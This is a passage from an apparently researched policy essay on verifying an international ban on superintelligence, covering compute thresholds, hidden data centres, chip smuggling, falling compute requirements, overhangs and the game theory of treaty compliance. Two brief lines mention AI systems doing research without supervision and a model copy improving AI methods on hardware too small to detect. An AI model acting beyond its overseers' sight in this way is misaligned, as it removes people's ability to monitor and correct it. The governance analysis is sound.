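Large declared sites pose a different danger, *breakout*, in which a country openly abandons the limit and races to the forbidden result before others can respond. With 100,000 chips, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of an international airport, so they would arrive too late unless they were already inside. The draft does keep inspectors at the sites continuously, at least at first, because remote chip monitoring is not yet secure enough. Their presence would also help against breakout, but they could only raise the alarm, and other governments would have to stop the run.

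The drafters chose 10²⁴ FLOP as a level they thought safe, with some room to spare, and passing it would not in itself produce a superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. If it took 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need 63 years, one of 10,000 about six years, and one of 100,000 under eight months. On that assumption, a ban could survive many violations by small clusters, and inspectors would mainly have to find sites with 10,000 chips or more. The compute required will fall as training methods improve, so inspectors will have to find smaller sites.

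### How small a site outsiders can find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) looked for the size at which each method of detection stops working. They put it at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for a site that nobody is trying to conceal. Such a site can be recognised by its cooling, because it fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs the kind of cooling towers that normally serve much larger buildings. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

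The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like the equipment on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. An installation of 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. The world has between 335 and 1,325 known data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but a 100-chip site draws about as much power as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

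Their figure of 10,000 chips rests mainly on one test, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but the buildings in the test were not disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state were actively hiding its work, nobody could rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. This is the most serious finding against a verifiable treaty, because a site of 10,000 chips would pass the prohibited level in little more than two days.

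Besides studying images, inspectors could trace the many specialised parts that data centres need in addition to chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests asking the suppliers of those parts where they sent them, checking construction for hidden rooms, and questioning implausible declarations, such as an AI company's claim that it spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. These methods would work less well if developers could spread one training run over many small sites, which researchers are getting better at. The MIRI draft restricts research on that technique for this reason.

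Detection depends heavily on who is hiding the chips. A government that wants to find a 50-chip cluster on its own territory can demand sales records, search the premises and charge the owner. The 16-chip limit is still hard to enforce, but police forces do this kind of work. A foreign government has no such powers, and the host country's police will not look for a secret site that their own government runs. Small clusters are therefore mostly a problem for domestic law enforcement, and the issue between Washington and Beijing is sites large enough to need a state's protection.

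### What chip smuggling shows

If buildings are hard to find, governments can track chips instead. Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because every advanced chip is made in one of a few factories. A chip that inspectors have tracked from the factory to a declared site cannot end up at a secret one.

The best real-world test of that idea is the American effort to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, which has gone badly. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges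 chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

Senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled them, but Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. Nvidia therefore cannot say where some of its chips went, even though it has more information about them than any treaty inspector would start with.

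Chip smuggling is large enough to matter. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A tenth of the lower figure would fill a site of 10,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work could trace much of the rest and would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Locating chips is also harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI had matched only about 15 per cent of the chips to particular buildings, although it was looking only for large ones.

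Advocates can fairly answer that export controls are a weak form of tracking. They regulate the sale, officials make few checks on where the chips go afterwards, and China has no duty to help. A smuggler today only has to deceive a seller. Under the MIRI draft, the smuggler would have to remove chips from a supply that two rival governments were counting by serial number, and moving any chip would require 14 days' notice.

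That answer works for chips made after the treaty begins, but not for those already missing. A treaty would have to start with an inventory, but existing estimates of smuggled chips differ by a factor of ten. The problem should shrink with time, since AI chips usually last only a few years and a secret project could not easily replace them. However, a state that had hidden 10,000 chips before signing could still do a great deal of training in those years. Governments should therefore start counting chips long before they agree on a ban, as the drafters also recommend.

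### Checking research

Counting chips is least effective at stopping research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, the treaty's lead author, cites a study of the new methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable", and the treaty would let anyone own one twice that size without monitoring.

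Two things limit the damage. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster to learn which of its ideas worked at scale. There are also few people who can do this work. The leading companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher puts the relevant population in the thousands or tens of thousands. An intelligence agency could notice if several dozen of these people stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

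He lists 28 ways to check on research and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against covert projects. Governments could set up both quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial fraud between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also conduct interviews now and have several employees sign statements that no illegal work is under way. The signed statements are cheap, but a competent violator would arrange for false ones. Lie detectors have not proved reliable enough for screening.

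Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. It concerns how many people would continue the research, and he doesn't estimate how likely the authorities would be to catch them.

All of this depends on secret projects needing people. If AI systems do a project's research, it needs fewer staff, so there are fewer people who might have second thoughts or whose departure from their old employer might be noticed. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this shift has begun. Scher expects that once AI can do the research well enough, a covert project will need only computing power, so he ranks secret data centres as the hardest problem of all. A treaty signed before then could rely on whistleblowers much more than one signed afterwards.

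### What inspectors could use today

The simplest methods need no new technology. Inspectors could visit known data centres now, count the chips, install cameras and seals, and return to check whether anything had moved. They could also confirm that a data centre was switched off. Scher and Thiergart think such physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

The missing technology would let inspectors learn what chips are doing without seeing everything on them. One proposal is a chip that reports its location, but an owner who extracted its secret key could make it report a false one. Another is to rerun a company's declared work in a data centre that both countries trust, but none exists. A third is a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the processor if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and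 test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most of the methods they surveyed to need years of development.

Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are somewhat more optimistic. They think governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install the equipment. Governments have been slow to make that effort. In August 2026, Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* described the work as that of a small group of engineers. It is also uncertain how well the first versions of the equipment would work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* questions whether limits on communication between servers, one of the cheaper ideas, would slow training much.

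The gap in technology mainly shows that a ban would be expensive, though it is often taken to show that a ban is unverifiable. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the new tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on. The chips that could train an illegal model are also used to answer customers' questions. A government that had to switch them off to prove its innocence would be giving up products that very many people use, which makes the treaty harder to sign even though inspectors could check it.

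Some advocates think inspections inside AI companies could make a shutdown unnecessary. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside staff at each country's leading AI companies. They could read the companies' messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, which many companies already keep for their own purposes. Inspectors could catch things that a chip count would miss, such as AI systems doing research without supervision. This would be a strong check on companies that governments know about. For hidden projects, the commentary proposes using sales records, satellite images and electricity use, which have the limits already described.

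### What inspections would expose

This kind of checking would reveal much that has nothing to do with superintelligence. A company's training code and data are among its most valuable secrets, and the MIRI draft would let a rival country's inspectors read them before every monitored run. The inspectors could not take any data away, but they could remember what they read. AI Frontiers answers that these secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs and foreign spies can bribe staff or break into networks. This is true to some extent, but inspectors could read everything every day, while spies usually get only fragments.

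While a ban held, a company would lose less if its secret methods for training very large models leaked, because nobody could legally use them. But if the ban collapsed, the country whose inspectors had learned the most would start the new race with an advantage. Each government would have to weigh that risk before letting the other's inspectors in.

Customers and researchers would lose some privacy too. To make sure nobody used a permitted model for banned research, someone would have to screen people's conversations with it, some of which are about medical and legal problems. Scher suggests automatic screening that passes only suspected violations to a person. He also considers monitoring software on researchers' computers and secure workplaces that ban phones. He warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Whistleblower schemes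 carry much less of that risk.

Military computers are the hardest case. No defence ministry wants a rival's inspectors near the machines it uses for intelligence or weapons work, and the MIRI draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites. This exception was probably unavoidable, since neither government would sign without it. But a government hiding a training run would have good reason to put it at one of these sites.

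## Falling computing costs and the claim that a ban only buys time

Algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a limit on training compute gets weaker over time, even if inspectors enforce it perfectly. Critics conclude that a ban could only postpone superintelligence, because someone could eventually build it on ordinary computers, and no inspectorate could monitor all of them.

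Researchers at MIRI, which wants a ban, accept much of this. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. They disagree with critics about how soon that could happen and whether the time gained before then would be worth having.

### How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date

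If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall from *C* to a lower amount *L* is

time in years = log(*C* ÷ *L*) ÷ log *r*.

The MIRI treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave runs below 10²² unsupervised. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which is roughly the past trend. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today will need 10²² in about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3), and a developer could then train it without supervision. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, this would take two years. The last column of the table starts from 10²⁷ FLOP, an arbitrary figure for superintelligence, since nobody knows how much compute it would need.

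| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Time from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The computing requirement would take longer to come within reach of household hardware. A graphics card with a tenth of an H100's speed, working at half its peak for a year, performs about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. Starting from 10²⁷ FLOP, the requirement would fall to that level in about 12 years if it dropped threefold a year, or just under six if it dropped tenfold. This estimate ignores memory, and such a card would probably have too little.

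Cheaper chips increase the number of operations a given budget buys, while better algorithms reduce the number a model needs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a lower figure, about 1.3 times, from work that separated cheaper hardware from better algorithms. Combined with a threefold algorithmic saving, the cost of reaching a capability falls by a factor of about 4 to 4.5 a year. A hundredfold fall in cost then takes a little over three years, compared with 4.2 years from the algorithmic saving alone.

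The treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters is partly protected against falling computing costs because it counts capacity in H100-equivalents. Better chips would make a legal cluster cheaper but would not raise the capacity it is allowed. The 16 H100s that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost between $66,000 and $135,000 after five years, and many more people could afford them.

### How fast requirements are falling

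The threefold figure comes largely from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8.4 months, or fallen 2.7-fold a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, at 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

Later estimates mostly fall in the same range. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a different method, tracking the falling price of running open-weight models and adjusting for cheaper hardware, and found about threefold. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models. Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold. At 60-fold, a compute limit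 would be out of date in little more than a year. Outsiders cannot easily check the higher figures because AI companies keep their newest methods secret.

A yearly average also hides sudden jumps. The best-known jump came in 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. It cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery under the treaty would lower a requirement of 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.4 × 10²³ as soon as people learned of it. Scher and colleagues find such jumps especially worrying because, unlike a steady decline, a single discovery may not give governments time to react.

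The transformer's advantage also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes from this work that algorithmic progress has so far mostly favoured large training runs. If so, someone with a small hidden cluster would gain much less from new methods than average rates of algorithmic progress imply, and a compute limit would stay effective for longer.

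A small-scale experiment supports this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of each year's public designs and public data from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take about seven years. However, the tests were easy, and the largest runs used a thousandth of the compute that the treaty leaves unsupervised.

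Other evidence favours the critics. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that progress at the frontier came mainly from more compute, with shared algorithmic improvements reducing compute needs only 7.5-fold over the period studied, but that the compute needed for more modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000 times. The latter figure is an extreme value and includes methods private to one developer or even one model. Still, a fixed compute threshold fails when last year's frontier capabilities can be reached with far less compute. The frontier's dependence on scale probably gives governments some extra years, but I would not count on it to preserve a limit indefinitely.

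### Why the fall in OpenAI's loss is not a compute saving

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that seem to show a sharp acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity, or *loss*, of OpenAI's models after the first stage of training, when they learn to predict text. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is METR's analysis of the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

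This doesn't mean that compute requirements are falling seven times as fast. Converting a fall in loss into a compute saving requires knowing how much more compute the old methods would have needed to produce the same fall. That depends on the lowest loss any model could reach, which nobody knows. This minimum is above zero because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable.

Suppose that loss falls from 0.600 to 0.444 in a year, and that with unchanged methods each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above the floor. The same fall in loss could then mean that the old methods would have needed about 20 times as much compute to match the new model, if the floor is zero, or about 1,950 times as much, if the floor is 0.3.

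Even if the floor were known, the total would still combine the effects of better methods and larger training runs. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of research and its unused compute at about the same time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. On this account, much of the apparent acceleration is OpenAI catching up after a delay.

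The measurements may also have problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into fragments, which can affect the score. It also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mainly because of later stages of training, so the losses didn't reflect much of the progress between the two models. The new data are a reason to expect faster progress, but they don't supply a new value for *r*.

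### Restricting research as well as compute

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research to slow the fall in computing costs. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Stopping large experiments might slow research on algorithms without any further law. Many ideas need a large run to show whether they work, and Patel and Han think research on model design mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable. Such advances would be of little use to someone forbidden to use more compute. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have concentrated on methods for large runs because compute was growing. Under a long-term limit, they might get better at small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

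Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At constant loss, their scores on a general capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier did overall, because developers kept improving the later stages of training. If that holds elsewhere, freezing the first stage of training would at most halve the rate of progress. But developers in this period could still run large experiments in the later stages, so a strict compute limit would probably slow progress more.

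Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects a smaller effect from holding compute constant. In his hypothetical example, a company's new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3 if it also scales up its training, and by 2.5 if it does not. But he considers companies that keep their current compute, whereas the treaty would push them far below it.

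Restricting research directly could gain much more time. At the upper end of Scher's guess, criminal penalties would cut research effort by 90%. If progress slowed in proportion, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take 42 years instead of 4.2. The remaining researchers would presumably pursue the best ideas first, so the actual delay would be shorter. If they progressed at a third of the former rate, the fall would take about 13 years.

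Restricting research could greatly hinder science. Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are "controversial and normally a bad idea". They would exempt specialised applications such as self-driving cars, and allow supervised training runs to use only approved methods. Ordinary work on data is harder to exempt because it produced most of the savings in Patel and Han's experiments. Much of that work consisted of collecting more web pages and filtering out the bad ones, so restricting it would affect many people who have no interest in superintelligence.

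The restriction also depends on few people having the necessary skills. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate, but his widest count, which includes all software engineers, is tens of millions. AI could make the number of skilled people much less important. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run, so a copy that could do AI research might keep improving methods on hardware too small to find. Scher sees one advantage in this shift, which is that governments can monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than they would face in monitoring people, although this helps only with systems they know about.

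### Lowering the limit each year

Governments could also lower the threshold as methods improve, which the MIRI draft allows. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and about 1.2 × 10²² after four to keep out the same capabilities. Delay in signing matters for the same reason. A treaty that took effect in three years with its threshold still at 10²⁴ would permit models that need 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, well above the limit in the Sanders-Casar bill.

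Someone would have to decide how far to lower the compute threshold, and the right level depends on methods that companies keep secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that the compute needed for a given capability differed by up to 61-fold between developers. A threshold suited to an average developer could therefore be much too high for the most efficient one.

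The limit on unmonitored clusters causes more trouble. Scher and colleagues say it would have to shrink at the same rate to give the same assurance. Sixteen H100-equivalents would become about five after one year and fewer than two after two. The limit would fall to a single chip in just over two and a half years and reach consumer machines soon afterwards. They doubt anyone could monitor those machines and think it would be wrong to try. Lowering thresholds is therefore a good way to maintain a ban for a few years, but over decades it works only if research has slowed too.

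### What the delay is worth

Many advocates accept that a ban would buy time and say this is their aim. Scher and colleagues would use the time to develop reliable ways of controlling advanced AI, and would consider lifting the halt once researchers had a years-long record of solving such problems. Governments could also prepare for mass unemployment and for the concentration of power in whoever controlled the technology. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, so they plan for decades. If computing costs fell threefold each year, a compute limit alone could plausibly provide five years, but a halt lasting decades would depend on restricting research as well.

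Estimates of how much safer a year of delay would make people rest mostly on judgement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Gan chose that figure so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, a target taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's results follow from this assumption and are not independent evidence for it.

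Its safety research is also equally productive at every level of capability. If researchers can learn to control a superintelligence only by studying systems close to one, they would learn less during a halt far below that level. This matters less for the other uses of delay, since a government doesn't need a stronger model to train inspectors or reform unemployment insurance.

This does little to support a permanent ban, such as the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. Supporters of such a ban would have to show that governments could prevent superintelligence indefinitely, and falling computing costs make that very hard unless research nearly stops.

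### Chips and ideas that pile up during a ban

Critics also respond to the case for delay by arguing that AI might advance suddenly once a ban ended. Companies would presumably keep buying chips to serve customers during the ban, and could use those chips for training when it ended. Researchers call this an *overhang*.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) illustrates the effect with a scenario in which compute quadruples every year and an AI company normally devotes half of it to research. A company that started a year late could follow the same path using only an eighth of its compute. If it went back to using half, it would have four times the research compute it would have had a year earlier.

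Gan uses the same growth rate and assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. In that model, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model's equations imply that a one-year pause at the start would shorten those 18 months to about 11, so the pause would delay superintelligence by only about five months. It would not bring superintelligence forward unless it led people to build extra chips.

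Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue on similar grounds that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the time gained. It might, since people would have less time to notice and correct problems at each new level of capability. Gan's model doesn't help much in judging this, because it treats an advance as equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year, apart from the safety research that could happen in between.

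Unused ideas can accumulate under a limit, as chips can. Larsen and colleagues warn that if a limit stops companies from using new methods but not from discovering them, those methods could leak to others or produce a sudden leap when the limit ends. OpenAI's steep improvement in 2026 may be a small example, if gw is right that it came from applying two years of research at once. Larsen and colleagues would also limit algorithmic progress, and they point out that governments could lift a limit gradually.

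Governments could prevent most of the hardware overhang by destroying existing chips and the plants that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to develop superintelligence. They propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and accept that this leaves less time to stop a country that breaks the treaty.

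The time a lagging country would need to catch up would keep shrinking as chips accumulated. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, but less than six months after two years of growth in computing capacity. Monitoring would have to improve to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months it would cost more than the agreement was worth to at least one side. The agreement could last 25.5 months if both countries also committed to safety research that the other could verify, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring were halved instead. All of these periods are shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project's plan calls for. Gan's figures are illustrative, and they assume that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months throughout the pause. A treaty that already tracked every new chip could slow that growth by limiting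 how many chips factories make.

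## States that refuse to sign or that sign and cheat

Every estimate of how long a ban could last assumes that the countries able to build a superintelligence have joined it. Critics doubt that they would, and raise three objections that are often conflated: a country that bans superintelligence alone loses its lead to rivals, some states will stay outside any treaty, and others will sign and keep building in secret. Better inspections help mainly with secret violations, and would do nothing for a country that had stopped alone while its rivals kept building openly.

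### A ban by one country

Critics call a one-country ban "unilateral disarmament". They assume that superintelligence would bring decisive military and economic power, that a rival is close behind, and that the rival would not stop too. If all of this is true, an American ban would let the rival build superintelligence first and would not delay it much.

Advocates concede much of this. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But matching today's models is far from building a superintelligence. Suppose American companies are three years from building one, and Chinese companies are following the same path six months behind. If the American companies stop, the Chinese companies get there in three and a half years, so the ban delays superintelligence by six months and a Chinese company builds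 it first instead of an American one. If the Chinese companies could work only half as fast without new American models to learn from, they would need seven years, and the ban would delay superintelligence by four years.

Recent estimates of the gap range from about three months to eight. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched the score of the best open-weight one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. That gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days on 3 December, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. American government testers put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind after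 testing it in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The gap may have narrowed since then. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought this result overstated the model's ability and guessed that it was about six months behind overall. These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. MIRI's figure of six months is still a reasonable middle estimate.

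The gap also doesn't show how fast China would move if America stopped. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, stolen secrets, returning employees and *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but it is much less useful for overtaking, because there is no better model left to copy. An American ban would therefore probably slow Chinese companies somewhat once they had caught up. It might also help them, because American researchers who could no longer do this work at home could move abroad.

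### Why the cheapness of safety rules does not rescue a ban

Some people cite the race with China to oppose any regulation of AI, which is a weak argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the safety rules then under discussion, which mostly required companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. He assumed that the tests would cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the price of training a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1 per cent of that price, and he allowed another 1 per cent for later rules such as outside audits. If America has 10 times as much computing power as China, a 2 per cent rise in costs reduces that to about 9.8 times.

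This doesn't carry over to a ban, which forbids the training run instead of making it slightly more expensive. A tenfold advantage in chips doesn't help if the law prevents companies from using them to train better models. Alexander accepts that much stronger rules could slow America substantially, and he notes that most people who want a pause want other countries to pause too. His estimate is a good answer for people who want to license and audit AI companies, which is one reason critics of a ban often prefer licensing.

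### The reply that a ban would be international

ControlAI replies that no country should have to go first. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour propose agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. They call a ban on new American data centres "unilateral disarmament". They would still welcome a national ban on superintelligence, because they think an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it. But they oppose giving up its precursors, such as chips and current AI models, unless other countries do the same, because armies, scientists and businesses depend on them.

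That distinction is sensible but hard to maintain in a statute, because many of the steps a useful ban has to forbid are precursors. ControlAI's own British draft would outlaw automated AI research before any other country had agreed to do the same. Britain would give up less than the United States would, since most leading companies are American, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Sanders-Casar bill is much more exposed to the objection. Its pause would take effect whether or not the government had secured the international agreements the bill tells it to seek.

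The MIRI treaty avoids the problem by starting with both the United States and China. But waiting for particular countries to join can delay a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Most nuclear powers stopped testing anyway. AI companies would have much less reason to stop before a treaty took effect, because their products earn money.

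### When holding back is the better choice

Whether two governments would want such an agreement depends heavily on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. A simple game illustrates this, in which two countries each choose to build a superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both build, neither gains an advantage, so each gets 0. But if either country builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case both get −100 instead.

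If the rival holds back, building is worth

10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*,

while holding back is worth 0. Building is therefore better when *p* is below 10/110, or 1/11, which is about 9 per cent. If the rival builds, the danger exists whatever the first country does. Building is then worth −100*p* and holding back is worth −10 − 90*p*, which is lower for any *p* short of certainty. The table gives a country's expected result at two values of *p*.

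| Chance of catastrophe | Own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Build | 7.8 | −2 |
| 2% | Hold back | 0 | −11.8 |
| 20% | Build | −12 | −20 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −28 |

At 2 per cent, building is best whatever the other country does, so both countries build and get −2 each, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back cannot solve it because each side gains by breaking the promise. At 20 per cent, a country does best by holding back if its rival does, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that it believes the other is keeping. But a country that expects its rival to build should build too.

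Assurance then becomes the main difficulty. In this game a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than (1 − *p*) ÷ 10*p*. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, it needs to be more than 40 per cent sure, and at 10 per cent, more than 90 per cent sure. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a global halt, but in this game that risk is barely enough, and only with excellent verification.

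The critical value of 1/11 depends on invented payoffs. If winning were worth 50 instead of 10, the critical value would rise to 1/3. It would fall if extinction were far more than ten times as bad as losing the race, which it might be. Losing might also be worse than the game assumes. A Lawfare essay that opposes the race grants that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. If losing had a payoff of -100, a country that saw a 20 per cent risk of extinction would need to be 87 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, rather than 40 per cent, before holding back itself.

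The game also has only two players, who choose once and at the same time, while real governments can watch each other and respond. It treats a hurried race between two countries as no more dangerous than one careful project. It assumes that both governments agree on *p*. If one leader thinks the risk is 20 per cent and the other thinks it is 2 per cent, the second will build regardless, and the first, knowing this, should build too. An agreement therefore requires both governments to be worried and each to know that the other is.

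Advocates mostly answer that leaders who understood the danger would not want to cheat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* makes this case on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It grants that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. In the game, building alone at a 5 per cent risk is worth 4.5, so even a calculating government would do it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the true risk is far higher, and that building a superintelligence with current methods would be "global suicide". If the risk is anywhere near their estimate, a government is plainly better off holding back than cheating.

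That reply works only if leaders come to share something like their estimate, and experts don't agree on one. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which only 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpassed people at every task. Amodei puts the chance that something will go catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. Heads of government would have to choose between such estimates while their defence ministries told them what a rival could do with a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, and Trump's September remark about winning superintelligence suggests that Washington has not moved far since.

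### Pressure on countries that stay outside

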